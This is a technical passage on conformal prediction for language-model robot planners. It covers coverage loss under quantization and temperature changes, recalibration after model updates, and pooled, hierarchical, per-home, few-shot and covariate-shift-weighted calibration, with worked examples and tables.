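Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the effect of quantization and temperature. They ran eight small language models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, in twelve configurations each, combining three levels of precision (16-bit, 8-bit and a 4-bit format called nf4) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). All twelve configurations of a model started from the same trained weights and used the same prompts and questions.

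The experiments used four benchmarks on which the model picks an answer from a list: MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions; CommonsenseQA; DBPedia-14, which asks for the category of a text; and MobileActions, a Google dataset for calling functions on mobile devices. The table gives coverage when the deployed model uses nf4 at temperature 0.5 and the target is 90%. "Matched" means calibration used this configuration too. The mismatched columns use thresholds from the other eleven configurations. All figures are averages over the eight models. The MobileActions figures and the last column come from averaging the published results for each model.

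| Benchmark | Matched | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst | Most cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 91.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 91.5% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 91.3% |

The MMLU-Pro result is far too large to be sampling error. Each threshold came from 2,500 questions, and coverage at that size typically varies by about 0.6 points between calibration sets. An engineer who tested only the matched configuration would have reported 90% coverage for a system that could cover barely half of the correct answers after a change of settings.

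How much of the loss comes from quantization is less clear. Doula and Mühlhäuser fixed the deployment temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the three levels of precision, which gave almost the same MMLU-Pro result, 64.8%. They conclude that temperature and quantization can each cause the problem alone. But nine of the eleven mismatched thresholds in each comparison also came from a different temperature, so these averages don't isolate quantization. An operator who only moves from 16-bit to 4-bit weights should not expect a loss of 26 points, but can't assume there will be no loss.

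### Why the same change can raise or lower coverage

Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the configurations from safe to dangerous, and they offer no theory to predict the direction of the effect. A partial explanation is that a lower temperature raises the model's confidence in its first choice and lowers its confidence in most of the others. On a hard benchmark, the first choice is right less often than the 90% target requires, so the threshold has to admit correct answers that the model ranked second or lower. Lowering the temperature pushes those answers below the threshold, as in the drawer example.

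On an easy benchmark, the model's first choice is right more often than the target requires, and the threshold can exclude some of the less confident first choices. A lower temperature then puts more of these choices above the threshold, while a higher temperature can leave the prediction set empty.

Qwen2.5-7B fits this pattern on DBPedia-14, where its first choice was right about 96% of the time. With nf4 weights and mismatched thresholds, it averaged 94.6% coverage at temperature 0.5, but only about 44% at the three higher temperatures, judging from the published averages. Most of the failures at those higher temperatures were empty sets. A robot following KnowNo's rule would stop and call a person, who would find no options to choose from. This is inconvenient, but much safer than confidently taking a wrong action, such as putting the metal bowl in the microwave.

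MobileActions is the closest of the four benchmarks to robot commands, because the model has to select an action. The worst mismatched threshold missed the coverage target for six of the eight models, although the losses look mild in the table. Gemma-2-2B had the lowest coverage, at 85.7%. Coverage was lower when the deployment temperature varied. With the worst threshold at each of the four temperatures, it averaged 68.2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 75.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, again mostly because of empty sets.

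Even a small loss of coverage compounds over several steps. If coverage drops by two percentage points at each of three independent steps, coverage of the whole task falls from 85% to about 80%.

### Using the most cautious threshold

When the configuration may vary, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating each one separately and always using the lowest of the resulting confidence thresholds. Coverage can't be lower than with the correct threshold for the current configuration, because the lowest threshold admits every action that the correct one would. The guarantee holds for every configuration that the engineer calibrated, but not for any other.

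This could be useful for a robot that switches to a smaller onboard model whenever it loses its internet connection, but it can make prediction sets much larger. On MobileActions, averaged over the four temperatures with nf4 weights, the most cautious threshold increased Gemma-2-2B's average prediction set from 1.2 actions to 4.2. On MMLU-Pro, the average set for the eight models grew from 7.1 answers to 8.9, out of about 9.5 available, which makes the threshold nearly useless even though it is valid.

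They also tested a method that infers the configuration from the model's predictions and then uses the most cautious threshold among the plausible ones, but it often produced even larger sets. When the configurations are known in advance, a better solution is for the robot's software to look up its own configuration and load the matching threshold.

### Changing the model and calibrating again

Calibrating again after a change of model preserves the success rate, but the help rate can rise. When KnowNo switched from PaLM-2L to GPT-3.5, its help rate rose from 67% to 86%. Ren and colleagues also tried a version of PaLM-2L further trained to follow instructions. Its success rate was 86% and its help rate was again 67%, but the average prediction set shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86, so the robot's questions offered fewer choices on average.

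Ren and colleagues do not report what happens when GPT-3.5 is used with PaLM-2L's threshold, as it would be after an unannounced model update. Coverage would probably have fallen, because GPT-3.5 was biased against the letters A and B, and when the five options are shuffled, a single correct answer lands on one of those letters 40% of the time.

Switching to a more accurate model carries less risk. With five options whose confidences add up to 1, the model's top choice has a confidence of at least 0.2. If the old threshold is 0.2 or lower, the top choice always enters the prediction set, so coverage can't fall below the new model's accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time would therefore meet an 85% coverage guarantee even without recalibration. But the operator can rely on this only if they know the model's accuracy on the robot's own tasks, including the ambiguous ones.

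### Relabelling and rescoring

Recalibration always requires new scores, but it doesn't always require new labels. With a fixed list of actions, as in S-ATLAS, the old labels stay valid, and the engineer can proceed as follows:

1. Take the stored calibration prompts and their correct actions.
2. Run the updated planner on each prompt and record its confidence in the correct action.
3. Compute the nonconformity scores and the threshold as before.

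Scoring 28 actions at each step of 400 three-step tasks with one robot would take 33,600 queries, which a computer can run overnight without anyone taking part.

There is an exception when several actions are acceptable, because the calibration sequence then depends on which one the model scores highest. Suppose a mission is to bring a tomato and an apple to the sink in either order. If the old model gave fetching the tomato first the higher score and the new one gives it to the apple, the stored prompts for later steps describe the wrong history. Rescoring still works if the engineer recorded every acceptable sequence or has a program that can check new ones. Otherwise, someone has to label the new sequence.

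KnowNo's labels are the letters of options that the old model wrote, so when the model changes, someone has to label the new model's options. A program could save some of this work by copying the old judgement whenever a new option is worded exactly like an old one for the same scenario.

The robot could also keep using the old model to write the options and use the new one only to score them. The labels then stay valid, but the robot has to run two models, and the old one will still leave out the same correct actions as before.

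| What changes | Planner writes the options | Fixed action list |
|---|---|---|
| Model, precision or temperature for scoring only | Rescore | Rescore |
| Model or prompt that writes the options | Relabel and rescore | Does not apply |
| Object detector | Run it on stored images, relabel and rescore | Run it on stored images and rescore |
| Actions the robot can perform | Relabel and rescore | Check labels where a new action could be correct, then rescore |

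The detector row applies only if the engineer kept the camera images. If only the text descriptions were saved, someone has to set up the scenes again. This is necessary even if the new detector is more accurate, because a description that now mentions a second mug can split the planner's confidence between two mugs.

Published scenarios may no longer be suitable for recalibration. KnowNo's kitchen tasks have been online since 2023, so a newer language model may have seen them in training. It could then be more confident in the correct options on those tasks than on a family's new requests, which would set the confidence threshold too high.

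### A policy that keeps learning

Further training of the policy does not affect the confidences in KnowNo or S-ATLAS, because the policy acts only after the planner has chosen, so the threshold remains valid. The training can change how often the robot drops things, so the operator should measure that rate again.

A Carnegie Mellon University system, described in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), uses a different order. The policy first proposes ten possible movements. A world model (a learned simulator) predicts the result of each, and a Gemini model describes the results in words. A second Gemini model then assigns confidences to the descriptions and to "none of the above". Calibration uses 80 pairs of starting scenes and instructions, with a target of 85%.

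If the prediction set contains several options, the robot asks what the user meant. If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes over the controls and demonstrates the correct movement. The researchers train a small additional policy on these demonstrations and later apply its corrections to half of the proposed movements.

This training changes the list of proposals from which the planner chooses. Before training, the robot might be unable to put a block in the left hole, so the correct label is "none of the above". After training, one of its ten proposals may succeed, which would make the old label wrong. Yuan and colleagues recognise that the policy's proposals shift and say that they recalibrate after the update. The main text describes this step in one sentence and doesn't specify whether they collected new scenarios or relabelled the old ones.

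Rescoring alone would not be enough, because the descriptions are new. The tasks also have two or three phases, and each later phase starts from the result of the previous movement, so someone has to rerun the robot and relabel the options for those later phases.

After the update, the robot succeeded in 85% of 40 trials of placing a cup in a bin, up from 75%. Success rose from 62.5% to 72.5% for inserting a block and from 57.5% to 67.5% for a simulated task with a nut and a peg. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower rates on these two tasks to the world model's difficulty with precise contact. A justified request for a demonstration doesn't count as a success here, so a rate below 85% doesn't necessarily mean coverage missed its target. The results also don't show how much recalibration contributed, because they don't include an updated policy that kept the old threshold.

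Their tests also show that the wording of a prompt can strongly affect the help rate, and that a prompt that seems more careful can make the robot much less useful. When they asked the model to reason step by step before giving its confidences, the robot often asked for clarification in nearly every task, including ones with clear instructions.

### Settings to freeze and record

An operator who wants to keep a threshold valid should freeze the following settings and store them with it:

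- the exact version of every model in the system, including any that writes options or describes scenes, with a copy of the weights where possible;
- the numerical precision, the software that runs the model and the type of processor;
- the temperature and other sampling settings, both for writing options and for scoring them;
- the full text of every prompt, including the worked examples, the order of objects and robots, and the rules for adding earlier conversation;
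- any knowledge base from which the planner retrieves examples;
- the object detector's version, its cut-off for reporting an object, the names it can use and the position of the camera;
- the action list, or the rules for writing, shuffling and completing the options;
- the policy's version, if the options depend on its movements;
- the formula for the nonconformity score, the error level, N, δ if the guarantee uses it, and the resulting threshold.

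To make recalibration possible, the operator should also keep the original camera images, each user's goal in words, all the acceptable actions, and the options and confidences from the last calibration. Rerunning a few dozen of the stored prompts after every software update is an easy way to check whether the confidences have changed.

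## One calibration set for all homes or one for each

Even if an operator installs robots with the same frozen model, prompts and detector in a thousand homes, the homes and the people in them will differ. The operator can pool tasks from many homes and use one threshold everywhere, or collect tasks in each home and compute a separate threshold for it. Pooling requires no work from new customers, but its guarantee holds only on average across homes. For each household to have its own guarantee, someone there has to answer dozens of questions about what they meant by their instructions.

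### Four hundred tasks from ten homes

Suppose the operator labels 40 tasks in each of ten homes and computes the threshold as if the 400 were independent draws. The next task comes from an eleventh home. Tasks from one home resemble each other because the same people phrase the requests and the robot works with the same cupboards. The rank proof requires that nobody could pick out the new task from the 401 at better than chance, but here the new task is easy to identify because it is the only one without 39 others from the same home.

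In the extreme case, every task in a home has the same score. The 341st smallest score then belongs to the ninth-easiest of the ten homes. The eleventh home is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to eleventh, so coverage is 9/11, or 82%, instead of 85%.

Real tasks resemble each other less than that, and the main effect is that the threshold varies more from one calibration set to the next. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this, which converts K homes with n tasks each into an equivalent number of independent tasks:

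equivalent tasks = Kn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two tasks from the same home, where the outcome is whether the prediction set contains the correct action. If a threshold gives half the homes 95% coverage and the other half 75%, ρ is about 0.08. The same 400 labels are then worth very different amounts:

| Homes | Tasks from each | Equivalent independent tasks |
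|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 99 |
| 40 | 10 | 234 |
| 100 | 4 | 324 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 |

An operator with a fixed labelling budget should therefore spread it over as many homes as possible.

### Exchangeability at two levels

*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) defines a weaker condition, hierarchical exchangeability, that suits data of this kind. Reordering the groups, or the observations within any one group, must leave the joint distribution unchanged. In the paper's example, researchers sample classrooms in a city, then children within each classroom, and make a prediction for a child from a new classroom. For a robot, the groups are homes and the observations are tasks.

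Both parts can fail in practice. If the ten homes belong to the company's engineers, or to customers who volunteered to label tasks, a paying customer's home is not exchangeable with them. Within a home, people may test a new robot with easy tasks before they trust it with hard ones.

The simplest valid remedy is to use one task per home, as Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas proposed in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018). The operator picks one task at random from each home, discards the others and calibrates as usual. Each remaining task is then a random task from a random home, just like the next customer's task, so the ordinary rank proof applies. The pick has to be random because taking each home's first request would calibrate the robot only for first requests.

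Several robotics projects treat the environment as the unit of calibration. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) calibrated a four-legged robot's obstacle detector on about 400 environments. Each environment contributed one score, the amount by which the software had to enlarge the detected boxes to enclose every obstacle from every sampled viewpoint. In 100 new simulated environments, the rate of missed obstacles stayed below each limit they tried. A version that averaged errors over viewpoints exceeded every limit, mainly because the robot's movements changed which viewpoints it encountered. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) also counts each environment as one draw.

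A worst-case score like this would be too strict for household requests. A family makes thousands of requests in a year, and for at least one of them the planner will assign almost no confidence to a correct action. A threshold low enough to include that action would make the robot ask about nearly every request.

*CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 500 simulated episodes to calibrate a robot that searches buildings for an object. Each episode had a randomly chosen scene, starting position and target object, and the paper treated the episodes as independent. That assumption is correct for later episodes from the same pool of scenes. But if the pool held far fewer than 500 scenes, many episodes shared a scene, and a building from outside the pool would be like the eleventh home.

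### Using every task from every home

Calibrating on only one task per home leaves most of the labels unused when each home has supplied 40. Dunn and colleagues offer three other methods, and Lee and colleagues add a fourth, hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP).

| Method | How it sets the threshold | Guaranteed coverage in a new home |
|---|---|---|
| One task per home | Calibrates on one random task from each home | 1 − ε |
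| Repeated subsampling | Draws one task per home many times and averages the resulting ranks | 1 − ε |
| Distribution pooling | Averages the homes' score distributions | 1 − ε only as the number of homes grows |
| Double conformal | Calibrates within each home at ε/2, then across homes at ε/2 | 1 − ε, usually with far more coverage than needed |
| HCP | Averages the homes' score distributions and reserves a share for the new home | 1 − ε |

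Dunn and colleagues proved a coverage guarantee of only 1 − 2ε for repeated subsampling, although the method's coverage was higher in their tests. Lee and colleagues raised the guarantee to 1 − ε by showing that the method amounts to HCP on resampled data. Their proof also requires the number of tasks per home to be exchangeable across homes.

HCP works as follows.

1. Give each of the K homes a total weight of 1/(K+1), divided equally among its tasks.
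2. Give the remaining 1/(K+1) to an infinitely high score, which stands in for the new home.
3. Choose the smallest q̂ for which the scores at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − ε.

With ten homes of 40 tasks each, every task has a weight of 1/440. A target of 85% then requires the 374th smallest score, while ordinary calibration would use the 341st, which guarantees only 341/440, or 77.5%, in a new home. Weighting homes equally also prevents a home with many requests from dominating the calibration. If one home supplied 1,000 requests and nine others supplied five each, ordinary pooling would take 96% of its scores from the first home.

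The minimum sample size from ordinary calibration now applies to homes instead of tasks. A 95% target requires at least 19 homes. With only 18, every prediction set includes every action, even if each home supplied 10,000 tasks.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on simulated numerical data with a target of 80%. With ten calibration groups of two observations each, HCP covered 85.5% of new cases, one observation per group 81.8%, distribution pooling 76.6% and double conformal 89.4%. With 50 groups of five, HCP and one observation per group were both within 1.5 points of the target, and their prediction intervals had almost the same average width. HCP's widths varied less between calibration sets because its threshold does not depend on a random choice of observation from each group.

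Dunn and colleagues also used real data from 18 commercial drivers who slept only three hours a night for nine nights. They tried to predict the reaction times of a driver who was not in the calibration data. With a 90% target, distribution pooling covered 87% of the reaction times, using one observation per driver covered 94%, and repeated subsampling covered 95%. Several drivers had unusually large or unusually small errors on all their days, so errors from the same driver resembled each other, as tasks from the same home do.

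### What an average over homes leaves out

Even if the operator does all this correctly and the fleet's average coverage is 85%, half the homes may have 95% coverage and the other half 75%. With that split, if a thousand homes each give the robot ten tasks a day, the planner would fail 1,500 times a day, with 1,250 of those failures in the same 500 homes. Coverage in those homes stays at 75% for as long as the threshold is in use. The dataset-conditional guarantee doesn't help them, because it applies only to average coverage across homes. Recruiting more calibration homes only makes the average more accurate.

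The average also gives each home equal weight, regardless of how many tasks it requests. If the homes with 95% coverage request 5 tasks a day and the homes with 75% request 15, only 80% of all tasks in the fleet have the correct action in every prediction set. An operator that advertises a success rate "per task" would have to weight each home by the number of tasks it requests.

Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, give a guarantee that is closer to what a customer would want. In a new home, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction sets cover at least a share 1 − ε of the tasks. Here δ is mainly the share of homes that the operator is willing to leave below the target. The threshold comes from two rankings:

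1. In each calibration home, compute the q̂ that this home would need on its own.
2. Sort these values across the m homes and take the one in position ⌈(m+1)(1−δ)⌉.

The new home's q̂ is equally likely to take any rank among the m+1 values, so the chosen value is high enough for that home with probability at least 1 − δ. This argument requires only that the homes be exchangeable. Tasks within a home can depend on each other in any way, which helps when a request for a mug leads to a request to wash it.

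The operator needs at least 9 calibration homes to protect 90% of homes, and at least 99 to protect 99%. Each calibration home must also have enough tasks to compute its own q̂, which means at least 6 at an 85% target. The difficult homes then determine the threshold used in every home. In the example above, protecting 90% of homes requires a threshold that suits the harder half, so the easier half gets well over 95% coverage and the robot asks more questions there than it needs to.

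Duchi and colleagues found that prediction sets can be very large when there are few groups. In one experiment, they predicted dopamine concentrations from the readings of 15 electrodes and built the sets from only five of the electrodes, with about 20,000 observations each. For δ below 0.33, the prediction set was the whole range from 0 to 2,000 nanomolar, and more observations per electrode would not have changed this.

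They also argue that it is essentially impossible to give a useful guarantee for every particular environment without assumptions about how environments differ. An operator who wants to promise 85% to one specific household needs labelled tasks from that household.

Pooling works best when tasks are about equally hard for the planner in every home. Labeling one random task from each of 400 homes takes an hour and a half, new customers have a valid threshold from the first day, and the operator rescores only one set of tasks after a model update. If coverage varies by only a percentage point or two between homes, local calibration would add much more work and probably more variation than it removed.

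### Calibrating each home separately

Outside language-model planning, robots are often calibrated where they will be used. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) describes this as the convention for robots that predict their own motion, and calls it a significant shortcoming. A vehicle, for example, might have to drive the whole of a new road to learn which parts are icy. The paper's method instead uses data from visually similar environments, and in tests on a simple simulated vehicle it was about as safe as methods that used local data. Collecting calibration data for a household planner doesn't require risky motion, because the user can state the goal before the robot moves. As of December 2026, no published study seems to recalibrate a language-model planner in each home.

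An installation could proceed like this.

1. Start with the pooled threshold, so the robot is usable immediately.
2. Let the software select one request in five at random. The selection must not depend on what the user asks for or how confident the planner is.
3. For each selected request, run the planner, then ask the user what they meant and which other results would have been acceptable, even if the robot would have acted without asking.
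4. Store the goal in words, the camera images, the speaker and the date.
5. After a number of tasks fixed in advance, compute the home's own threshold.

An operator who has both a local and a pooled confidence threshold shouldn't keep whichever one makes the robot ask fewer questions, because this favours thresholds that are too high by chance. Always using the lower of the two is safe, for the same reason as when the model's configuration may vary.

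The table shows the true coverage that homes would get with an 85% target, calculated from the Beta distribution for independent tasks. The collection times assume ten requests a day.

| Local tasks | Time to collect | Average coverage | Range for the middle 90% of homes | Homes below 85% | Homes below 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 days | 85.7% | 72–96% | 40% | 9% |
| 50 | 25 days | 86.3% | 78–93% | 36% | 2% |
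| 100 | 50 days | 85.1% | 79–91% | 46% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 200 days | 85.0% | 82–88% | 48% | Almost none |

Adding calibration tasks makes the shortfalls smaller but doesn't reduce the number of homes that fall below 85%, because the method is designed for average coverage of 85% whatever the size of the set. An operator who wants few homes below the target could use the highest of 20 scores as the threshold. That would give 96% of homes at least 85% coverage, but average coverage would rise to 95% and the robot would ask more questions.

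Whether local calibration is an improvement depends on how much homes differ under the pooled threshold. Let τ be the standard deviation of coverage between homes. Local calibration with N tasks has a standard deviation of about √(ε(1−ε)/(N+2)), so it reduces the variation when:

N > ε(1−ε)/τ² − 2

| Variation between homes under the pooled threshold (τ) | Local tasks needed to reduce it, 85% target |
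|---|---|
| 10 points | 11 |
| 5 points | 49 |
| 3 points | 140 |
| 2 points | 317 |

In the fleet with homes at 95% and 75% coverage, τ is 10 points, so even 20 local tasks help. The operator can estimate τ in a pilot, but has to allow for the variation that chance adds. If each pilot home supplies 40 tasks, measured coverage will vary by about 5.6 points even between identical homes. A measured variation of 8 points would then imply a true τ of about √(8² − 5.6²), or 5.7 points.

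The case for local calibration is strongest in homes where people use private meanings, such as "the usual mug" or "my shelf". A pooled set can include such requests, but it can't be used to estimate how often the planner misunderstands a particular family. A person who depends on the robot for daily care may also be more willing to answer 50 questions in a month than to accept a below-average success rate for years. However, the robot may keep asking questions after that month, because local calibration can enlarge its prediction sets. In the phone-motion study by Garcia-Ceja and colleagues, calibrating on a person's own data raised coverage but also produced larger sets.

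A local threshold becomes outdated when the home changes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changing conditions, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons why a guarantee from old data no longer strictly holds, and says long deployments need re-fitting. For a home robot, the obvious times to collect a new calibration set are when the family moves, someone new starts giving instructions, or a new kitchen changes what is in the drawers. If someone moves out, the operator can delete that person's tasks and recompute the threshold from the rest, provided enough remain.

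### A threshold for each group

A compromise, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to sort tasks into groups and compute a separate threshold for each. The rank proof then applies within each group, so every group gets its own 85% guarantee. The groups could be types of instruction, home or user. The robot must be able to identify the group before it acts, using a rule that the operator fixed before calibration. For example, the operator can group requests by whether they mention a drawer, but not by which drawer the user has in mind.

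*CovNav* (2026), which searches for objects in buildings, collected 50 viewpoints for each type of room to make its calibration set diverse. With a single threshold, the guarantee from such a set would still hold only on average across room types, with each type counting equally, and not for each type separately.

Each group needs at least the minimum number of tasks, and many more for a stable threshold. The number needed per group also grows with the number of groups. When an instruction combines L families of elements, the sample-size formula in *CompCPZ* replaces log(2/β) with log(2L/β). At the same allowed error and risk as before, five families require 2,159 examples each instead of 1,656, or almost 10,800 altogether. The families' error levels also add up, so three elements with a 5% error level each give an 85% guarantee for the whole instruction.

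When the groups are types of home, the sample size is again the number of homes. With one task per home, an 85% dataset-conditional guarantee with δ = 0.01 requires at least 29 homes of each type. Five types would need at least 145 homes, but a new customer would still not have to label anything.

This approach works best when an easily observed feature explains most of the difference between homes. If pooled calibration gives 75% coverage in homes with two similar drawers and 95% in all others, calibrating the two groups separately brings both to about 85%. An unreliable feature can make coverage worse for some homes. Suppose the operator labels a group "easy", but a fifth of its homes are hard. The group's average coverage at the pooled threshold is 91%, so separate calibration raises the confidence threshold until the average is close to 85%. Coverage in the group's hard homes may then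 fall below the 75% they had before.

### A few local tasks and many other homes

A new household might be willing to explain 16 requests but not 100. Few-shot conformal prediction estimates the home's threshold from those few examples and uses data from other homes to correct the estimate. *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method. In that paper, a "task" is a whole prediction problem with its own data, so it corresponds to a home here.

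1. Divide the other homes into a training group and a calibration group.
2. On the training homes, train a small model that takes the scores of k tasks from a home and predicts the q̂ which that home would need if it had plenty of data.
3. On the calibration homes, compare these predictions with the homes' full score distributions. Find the smallest correction Λ that brings average coverage to 1 − ε, after reserving a place for the new home.
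4. In the new home, label k tasks, predict q̂ from their scores and add Λ.

In an invented example, the pooled q̂ is 0.79, while the scores from a new home's 16 tasks suggest 0.60. If Λ is 0.05, the home gets a q̂ of 0.65, which raises its confidence threshold from 0.21 to 0.35. The robot asks fewer questions there because the household's requests are easy for the planner to interpret. A household with vague requests would get a lower threshold and more questions.

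The method assumes that the homes are exchangeable, and its guarantee is again an average over homes. A family unlike any in the training group may get a poor prediction, and the correction doesn't protect that family in particular. Coverage in each home approaches the target only as k grows and the predictions become accurate. The method also needs many labels from other homes. Labeling 100 tasks from each of 100 homes would take about 37 hours at KnowNo's single-step speed, although the operator does this once for the whole fleet.

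Fisch and colleagues tested the method on images, on sentences that describe a relation between two things, and on the chemical activity of molecules. For images and sentences, the model had to choose among ten unfamiliar classes, given 16 examples of each. The table compares the average number of classes in the method's prediction sets with the average for ordinary conformal prediction on the same few examples.

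| Target | Images, ordinary | Images, few-shot | Sentences, ordinary | Sentences, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10.0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.84 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.25 | 1.12 |

At a 95% target, ordinary calibration needs at least 19 examples. With only 16, it had to include all ten classes, while the few-shot method met the target with fewer than half as many classes. At 80%, where 16 examples are enough, the benefit was much smaller. For the molecules, with 16 examples per problem and a 90% target, the average width of the prediction interval fell from 3.28 to 2.62.

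These results are encouraging for a fleet with strict targets and little local data, but the auxiliary problems in the experiments closely matched the new ones because both came from random or standard splits of one dataset. An operator whose first hundred customers live in city flats should expect weaker results when it starts selling to people in farmhouses.

Duchi and colleagues offer a simpler alternative that doesn't train a model. They label 20 or 30 examples in the new environment and use a high quantile of their scores as a measure of its difficulty. They divide each calibration environment's q̂ by its own difficulty, choose a value across environments as before, and multiply that value by the new environment's difficulty. In a test with wildlife cameras, 20 labelled images per camera made the prediction sets smaller on average, and coverage still met the guarantee. A planner's scores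 can't exceed 1, so multiplying by the difficulty could easily push q̂ past 1 and make the robot ask about everything. Using the negative logarithm of the confidence as the score would avoid this limit.

### Choosing by homes, labels and error level

The smaller the error level, the more tasks it takes to calibrate a home on its own. To keep the standard deviation of coverage at a third of the error level, a home needs about 50 tasks at a 15% error level, 170 at 5% and 890 at 1%. At two labelled tasks a day, collecting 890 would take well over a year, and the home is likely to change in that time.

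The table gives a reasonable starting point for homes that differ noticeably. "Pooled" means HCP or one task per home, and "ask" means no useful guarantee is available, so the robot should ask every time.

| Other homes with labelled tasks | Labelled tasks in the new home | 15% error level | 5% error level | 1% error level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | Pooled | Ask | Ask |
| 100 | None | Pooled | Pooled | Pooled, with many questions |
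| 1,000 | None | By group | By group | Pooled |
| 10 | 20 | Local | Local, using the highest score | Ask |
| 100 | 20 | Few-shot | Few-shot | Pooled, with many questions |
| 100 | 50 | Local | Few-shot | Pooled, with many questions |
| 100 | 200 | Local | Local | Local, using the highest score |
| Any number | 1,000 | Local | Local | Local |

As a customer's home accumulates labels, the operator can switch it to methods further down the table. The operator should decide in advance how many local tasks will trigger each switch, because switching whenever another threshold looks more convenient would undermine the guarantee.

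## Adjusting the threshold when local labels are scarce

Even the few-shot method needs some labelled tasks from the new home, and at first there may be none. The robot's log contains scenes and instructions, but not the users' goals. Several corrections reuse labelled tasks from other homes and adjust the threshold using either this log or an assumption about how much the new home can differ.

### Reweighting old tasks to match the new home

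Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, gave the standard correction for covariate shift. Let x be a planner's input, meaning a scene and an instruction. Each old task gets a weight that measures how much likelier its input is in the new home:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

For a new task with input x, the method works as follows.

1. Add the weights of the N old tasks and the new one. Call the total W.
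2. Give each old score the share w(xᵢ)/W.
3. Give the remaining share, w(x)/W, to an infinitely high score, which stands in for the new task.
4. Choose the smallest q̂ for which the scores at or below it have a total share of at least 1 − ε.

If all the weights are equal, this is ordinary calibration. The proof changes only in the probability that each of the N+1 tasks is the new one, which is 1/(N+1) under exchangeability and the task's share of the total weight under covariate shift.

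In the earlier home, 90% of requests are ambiguous, compared with half of the 400 tasks in the calibration set. Clear tasks therefore get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and ambiguous ones 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The old threshold covered 98% of clear requests and 72% of ambiguous ones, or 144 of the 200 ambiguous calibration tasks. If the next task is ambiguous, W is 401.8, and the scores at or below q̂ need a total weight of at least 341.5. The 200 clear tasks contribute only 40, so q̂ has to rise to the 168th smallest ambiguous score. This raises coverage of ambiguous requests to about 84% and average coverage in the new home from 74.6% to about 85%.

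The correction can also lower q̂. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* explains, this happens when the inputs shift towards easier ones. The robot would therefore ask fewer questions in a household with mostly clear requests.

Reweighting makes the calibration set less informative, because the result depends mostly on the heavily weighted tasks. A common estimate of the effective sample size is:

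n̂ = (Σw)² / Σw² = 400² / (200 × 0.2² + 200 × 1.8²) ≈ 244

The standard deviation of true coverage between calibration sets rises accordingly, from about 1.8 points to 2.3.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. When they made some kinds of measurement more common in the test data, ordinary calibration achieved only 82.2% coverage. Reweighting raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. These figures are averages over 5,000 random splits of the data.

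The guarantee is only marginal. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that a stricter error level makes it hold for one fixed calibration set. How much stricter depends on the method of proof. In one example, a few inputs have a weight of about 21 and all others about 0.99. With a bound that scales with the largest weight, 400 tasks would count as only 19.

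### Estimating the weights

For a simple feature, the operator can estimate the weights by counting. If 90 of the first 100 logged requests are ambiguous, the estimated share is 90%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Counting needs no labels, because a person can see that "the drawer" has two possible meanings without knowing which one the user meant.

Tibshirani and colleagues note that when only one simple variable has changed in frequency, the weights can depend on that variable alone. This applies to the robot only if the ambiguous requests in the new home resemble the old ones. If the old ones concerned two drawers and the new ones concern six mugs, a weight of 1.8 doesn't correct for the difference.

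A more general approach is to train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it gives an input probability p of coming from the new home, the input's weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant factor that doesn't affect the result. This worked well for the wing data, which had five numerical features. Even there, one type of classifier sometimes gave a probability of 1, which would have made the weight infinite, so the researchers kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

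The problem is much worse for prompts that list a kitchen's contents. A classifier could recognise nearly every prompt from the new home by its object names, leaving the old tasks with almost no weight. *Conformal Inference under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with images and proposes an algorithm that avoids estimating the ratio.

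Very large weights also make the robot ask every time. If the old weights add up to 400 and the target is 85%, a new request with a weight above about 71 puts every action in the prediction set. Suppose "the usual mug" appears in one request in 1,000 in the old homes and one in ten in the new home. Its weight is 100, so the robot always asks, which is reasonable because 400 old tasks would probably contain no such request. The weight is undefined for a request that could never occur in the old homes. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the general condition that every input in the new setting must be possible in the old one.

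### Why reweighting does not repair intent shift

For a complete scenario, including the goal g, the ratio between the new and old probabilities has two factors:

[P_new(e, ℓ) / P_old(e, ℓ)] × [P_new(g | e, ℓ) / P_old(g | e, ℓ)]

Covariate-shift weights equal the first factor, with the second set to 1. Each input is equally likely for the two people with opposite tastes in food, so every weight is 1. The threshold therefore stays the same, and the second person's coverage stays low.

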